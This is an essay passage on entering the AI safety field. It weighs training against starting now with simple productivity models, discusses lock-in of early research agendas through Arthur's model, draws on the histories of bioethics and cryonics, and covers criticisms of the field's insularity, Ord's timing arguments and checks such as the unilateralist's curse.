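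Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says it hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles. He thinks finance, legal and personnel jobs often need no special knowledge of AI safety, but he expects hiring to be more selective for jobs that depend on such knowledge or on connections in the field. This helps explain how an organisation can receive hundreds of applications and still leave a post empty.

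Someone who entered AI safety in 2022 has had four years to acquire the knowledge and connections that employers now can't find. As assumed in the promotion arithmetic, growth has created senior posts, and it has done so faster than the field has produced people to fill them.

Experience from elsewhere can substitute for some of this, but moving into the field is often slow. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others with long careers in government or technology found that employers in the field couldn't tell what their experience was worth. A mid-career applicant may do better by applying for work where there is a specific shortage of people, such as security, than by competing with recent graduates for a research fellowship.

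### Entering now or training first

In Todd's example, a year's training makes someone 30% more productive. With every year valued equally, training first gives 5.2 years' worth of output over five years, compared with 5 for starting now. But if the value of one more person's work is inversely proportional to the number of people in the field, and the field grows by 21% a year, the five years are worth 1, 0.83, 0.68, 0.56 and 0.47. Starting now then gives about 3.5, while training first gives 1.3 times the last four years' total of 2.54, or about 3.3.

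Training is worthwhile only if the 30% gain in the last four years makes up for losing the first, so those four years together must be worth more than 3.33 times as much as the first. They are worth 4 times as much with equal weights, but only 2.54 times as much with 1/N weights.

| How much each year's work is worth | Start now | Train for a year first | Gain needed to justify training |
|---|---|---|---|
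| The same every year | 5.0 | 5.2 | 25% |
| Proportional to 1/N | 3.5 | 3.3 | 39% |
| Falls more slowly, with the exponent used for GiveWell | 4.4 | 4.4 | 30% |
| Proportional to 1/N, but the last two years count triple | 5.6 | 6.0 | 22% |

The last row reverses the result, and 80,000 Hours gives a reason to take the reversal seriously in its chapter on career capital. It argues that the most consequential moments will probably come when companies deploy truly advanced systems, perhaps irreversibly, or when governments sign key treaties, and it advises people to get into the best position they can before then. Training comes out ahead again, despite the crowding, if the importance of the work rises by more than about 12% a year, so the later years don't need to count triple.

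The comparison leaves out what people learn on the job. Suppose a first year of work in the field makes someone 10% more productive. Even with equal weights, starting now then produces 1 + 4 × 1.1 = 5.4, which is more than training produces. Nanda thinks he originally undervalued mentorship from researchers like Olah. The relevant figure is therefore how much more a person would gain from training than from the job they could get. Someone with no offer may have no such job, and so gives up much less by spending a year learning a scarce skill.

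Training can also take far less than a year. Daniel Ziegler already knew how to code when he emailed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, to ask how to get into technical AI safety. He and a housemate spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 important papers and implementing the main algorithms, and he then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Over a five-year horizon, six weeks of study needs to raise productivity by only 2–4% to make up for the time spent, with either equal or 1/N weights. Ziegler did this before the fellowships became so crowded, and the same six weeks might not be enough to get an offer today.

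## Avoiding early mistakes that become hard to undo

When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, and donating much of the income. The organisation thought this was a good option but wasn't confident it was the best, and promoted it because it brought easy publicity. Years later, many people still thought earning to give was its top recommendation, although it had said several times that most people should not do it.

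A person who can improve a small field's agenda can also damage it, and usually has to act before knowing much. A similar mistake in a large field would do little harm. 80,000 Hours considers global health fairly safe because the field is enormous, its reputation is established and its success is often measurable. It thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

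In a talk on accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer point out that the first person to speak about AI safety may tie their reputation to the idea and influence how others discuss it. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether they do it better or worse than the person who would otherwise have gone first.

### How early choices persist

Most people who hear about a new field give it very little attention, so a poor first impression is hard to correct. 80,000 Hours imagines someone who visits every millionaire who might fund a new idea before thinking through the objections. The donors say no and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Officials and scientists probably react similarly.

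People who are right can still make early mistakes that are hard to undo. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that infections fell sharply when doctors washed their hands, but after miscommunications and quarrels his hospital demoted him and abandoned the practice. Thousands of patients died of infection before later researchers proved him right.

A misleading framing can spread because journalists draw on earlier coverage. Even an accurate warning can have effects its author didn't want. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the risks of AI to a wide audience but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

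Recruitment then reinforces the original view. A group that states its beliefs attracts people who agree, and those people help choose the next recruits. Managers also find it hard to fire colleagues or drop a strategy, even one they know is poor.

Funding can keep a weak strategy going, as it did for a time in the American conservative legal movement. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how the movement's first public-interest law firms organised themselves by region and relied on local businesses, which dropped their conservative principles whenever these threatened profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this approach in a report for one of the movement's funders. Many foundations accepted the criticism and had moved their money to better organisations by the 1990s. Funders can therefore correct an early mistake, but in this case it took them about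 a decade.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how small early events can settle which of two technologies wins when each improves as more people adopt it. He had already set out the argument in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The argument applies equally well to two research agendas.

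Newcomers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each newcomer picks the agenda with the higher payoff at that moment and stays with it. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are:

- from A: a + r·n_A
- from B: b + r·n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people already on each agenda, a is larger than b, and r is the benefit of each additional colleague. Someone who prefers A will still join B if B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. People who prefer B have a similar limit. Once either agenda's lead passes the limit, everyone joins that agenda regardless of preference, and its lead keeps growing.

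Suppose people join the agenda they prefer unless the other is five people ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a gambler's random walk, in which each arrival moves it up or down by one with equal probability until one agenda wins. At the start, each agenda has a 50% chance of winning. If the first two arrivals prefer A, its chance rises to (2 + 5)/10 = 70%, and with a lead of four it reaches 90%. On average, one agenda wins after only 25 arrivals, and the quality of the two agendas doesn't affect which one it is.

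The worse agenda can also win when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose agenda A is worth 10 to the first person who chooses it and 1 more to each person who joins after that, while B starts at 8 and rises by 2 each time. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, so nobody tries B. Twenty people on A get 390 in total, but they would have got 540 on B. A funder could have persuaded the first person to choose B by adding slightly more than 2 to its payoff. The twenty-first person would get 30 from A and 8 from B, so by then the funder would have to add more than 22.

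All of this depends on options becoming more attractive as more people choose them. If each extra person makes an option less attractive, newcomers join the less popular one, and the two end up with equal shares. Research agendas show some of both effects. The easy results run out, so the next person's findings tend to be worth less. But a popular agenda also has more jobs, mentors, shared software and reviewers who understand the work. It can therefore keep attracting people because it is good for their careers, even after they could do more good elsewhere.

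Researchers can change agendas, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, so lock-in should be weaker in practice. Arthur also found that both options can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off.

He thought the most common real case was a sensible early choice followed by a change in conditions. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought it, and people still use it on machines that can't jam. An AI safety agenda designed before language models existed could survive in the same way.

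### Bioethics and cryonics

The founders of bioethics did about as well as early entrants can hope to. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that the profession mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers, theologians and others began working on them full time. When government commissions and courts took up these questions in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were already the experts.

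In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and instructors needed a textbook. Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available, so generations of doctors learned to think in its terms. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from early funders probably played a major role in these changes.

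This is good evidence for Todd's idea that people will turn to whoever studied a subject before it became urgent. But bioethicists gained their influence in the United States because doctors there had left the subject alone. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence.

The American founders of bioethics tended to be more cautious about new medical technology than doctors were. Bioethicists now hold more varied views, but the early laws and court decisions the founders influenced still have a large effect. People disagree about whether the change was good for medicine.

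Cryonics, the preservation of people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, went badly. Its advocates sought popular attention before doing much scientific work, and they were dismissive of mainstream cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures and were their most natural recruits. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists responded by calling them frauds, keeping them out of professional societies and threatening to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Only about 250 people had undergone the procedure by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

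Muehlhauser saw a similar pattern in molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects atom by atom, whose advocates antagonised chemists. He is very uncertain how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. Still, insulting scientists in neighbouring fields has little benefit, even if the claims are true.

### How leading scientists can deter newcomers

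A founder who behaves well can still hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a subfield when one of its leading scientists dies. Among 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm to find papers on the same topics as those each scientist had led in the five years before their death. This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

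After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, too little to distinguish clearly from zero. More important, the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of the new authors had not been active in the subfield before.

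Most of the dead scientists had not been using control over grants or journals to block newcomers. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure, which fits their finding that more newcomers entered after the deaths of more highly cited scientists. They also found weaker signs that, after a scientist died, collaborators on funding panels kept newcomers out.

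These scientists worked in mature areas of biomedicine and weren't necessarily founders. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. An 8.6% increase is also not evidence that leaders hold back most newcomers. But if the effect exists in AI safety, it could last a long time, because some of the field's leaders are in their twenties and thirties. To prevent this, leaders would have to invite challenges deliberately, since avoiding unfair behaviour isn't enough.

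### The criticism that AI safety is insular

Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes several of these routes. Many AI safety organisations depend on a small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends, partners and former colleagues at the organisations they are supposed to check.

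The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda's area. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers ignore their literature and rediscover old methods. But Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of this research, so the agenda was not completely locked in.

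Other critics worry about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this work to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes were too quick to see it. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

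People in the field reply that speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. That is surely true, but hiring acquaintances also leads a field to recruit people who think alike.

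The 2026 article calls for a broader political base for AI safety. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent experts named excessive insularity as one of the field's big mistakes. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organise will shape the result. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, replies that a popular movement could drop extinction risk in favour of causes with wider appeal, and could ruin the field's credibility with experts.

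One hire illustrates Leicht's worry. The Center for AI Safety made John Sherman its director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Leicht's objection applies to a mass movement, but not to the criticism of research. A team that studies scheming could ask psychologists and statisticians to look for flaws in its methods without organising protests.

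### The dispute over current alignment work

Some people in the field criticize it more harshly than outsiders do. One researcher who has worked in it for years thinks most current alignment research is useless, but says the same of most research in any field. This researcher believes the greatest value comes from helping people understand the situation.

A stronger objection is that current methods may work only on current systems. If they fail on AI much more capable than people, they will have helped companies build and sell stronger models without solving the problem that matters most. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether today's methods will also work on such AI.

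People who build the field answer that its effects go well beyond particular research results. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving accepts that growing the field can do harm, and that early concern about AI may have contributed to the founding of the leading AI companies. But the grantmaker argues that anyone who counts this as a harm should also count the movement now trying to prevent a catastrophe as a benefit, and that without this movement the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them.

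Another defender uses a hypothetical calculation. Suppose 10,000 researchers make AI more capable and 1,000 make it safer, and a training programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates make AI more capable. This helps if only the ratio matters, but if the speed of progress matters too, the calculation leaves out the harm of 500 more people speeding it up.

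Coefficient Giving also has evidence that field-building changes careers. In its 2023 survey of people who did such work or seemed likely to, 60% listed a programme or organisation its team funded among their four biggest influences. The figure is impressive, but it also means one funder helped train much of the field.

### Ord on the timing of work

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) what kinds of work people should do early. His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

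He gives four reasons to act early:

- Course setting: a correction helps more if people make it sooner.
- Self-improvement: a person who learns a skill early can use it for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent bringing people in could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has stages that have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so someone has to start in time.

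Ord thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as usual. He also warned that rapid growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

The people who set a field's course early are nearsighted too, a problem that Ord's essay doesn't fully address. Suppose a change of direction gains 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time can expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If they wait until they are right 80% of the time, but only half as much is at stake by then, they can expect to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so waiting is better. Acting early would be better only if they were already right more than 65% of the time.

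Money, general skills and political influence largely avoid this problem because people can redirect them later. Ord therefore favoured building these resources first and leaving most specific research until the danger was closer. When he wrote, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Forecasters now expect it much sooner, so the case for direct work is now stronger.

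Cotton-Barratt gave Ord another reason to do some direct work early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each contribution will have counted for more. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan their combined work around that uncertainty. One person doesn't have to prepare for every possible date if other people prepare for the others.

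### Checks for someone entering early

As a first remedy, 80,000 Hours recommends dropping any option that could set back the whole field, if there are good options that couldn't. When people think a plan's large benefits outweigh its large harms, they are relying on an estimate that is probably wrong in its details.

The next precaution is to start with steps that are easy to reverse. A researcher can send a draft to a few critics before publishing it, and a founder can run a project for a year before starting an institute. Rapid hiring is especially hard to undo because that would mean firing people. Even announcing a project may discourage others from working on the same problem. 80,000 Hours thinks it delayed similar career research in this way, and advises people to ask first who else has the same plan.

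It also suggests working in an area for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project. A person can still join early and spend those years inside the field. But a field of ten people may have nobody to supervise a newcomer, which is a reason to begin with lower-stakes work.

Consulting others matters most when one person acting alone could do damage. Suppose a project would be harmful, and each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. If anyone may go ahead, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. If at least half of them must approve first, the chance drops to about 0.2%.

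That calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten learned from the same mentors and always make the same mistake, the chance of a mistake is still 10% with a vote, about 60 times higher than if they erred independently. This is the best argument for asking outsiders as well as colleagues whether the project could do harm. Many people will think a new idea is pointless, which 80,000 Hours doesn't consider much of a reason to stop, but it would stop if a significant minority of informed people expected serious damage.

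Transferable skills make it easier to change direction. Statistics, software engineering, management and knowledge of how governments work are useful under almost any agenda, while expertise in one technique may lose its value if the technique stops being useful.

Finally, people can decide in advance what would make them change course. An interpretability researcher might write down that they will move to other work if, after 18 months, their method has found no planted flaw that simpler tests miss. They should do this at the start and give a copy to someone outside the subfield. In 18 months they may have a reputation and two junior colleagues who depend on the method, and it will be much harder to set a fair test.
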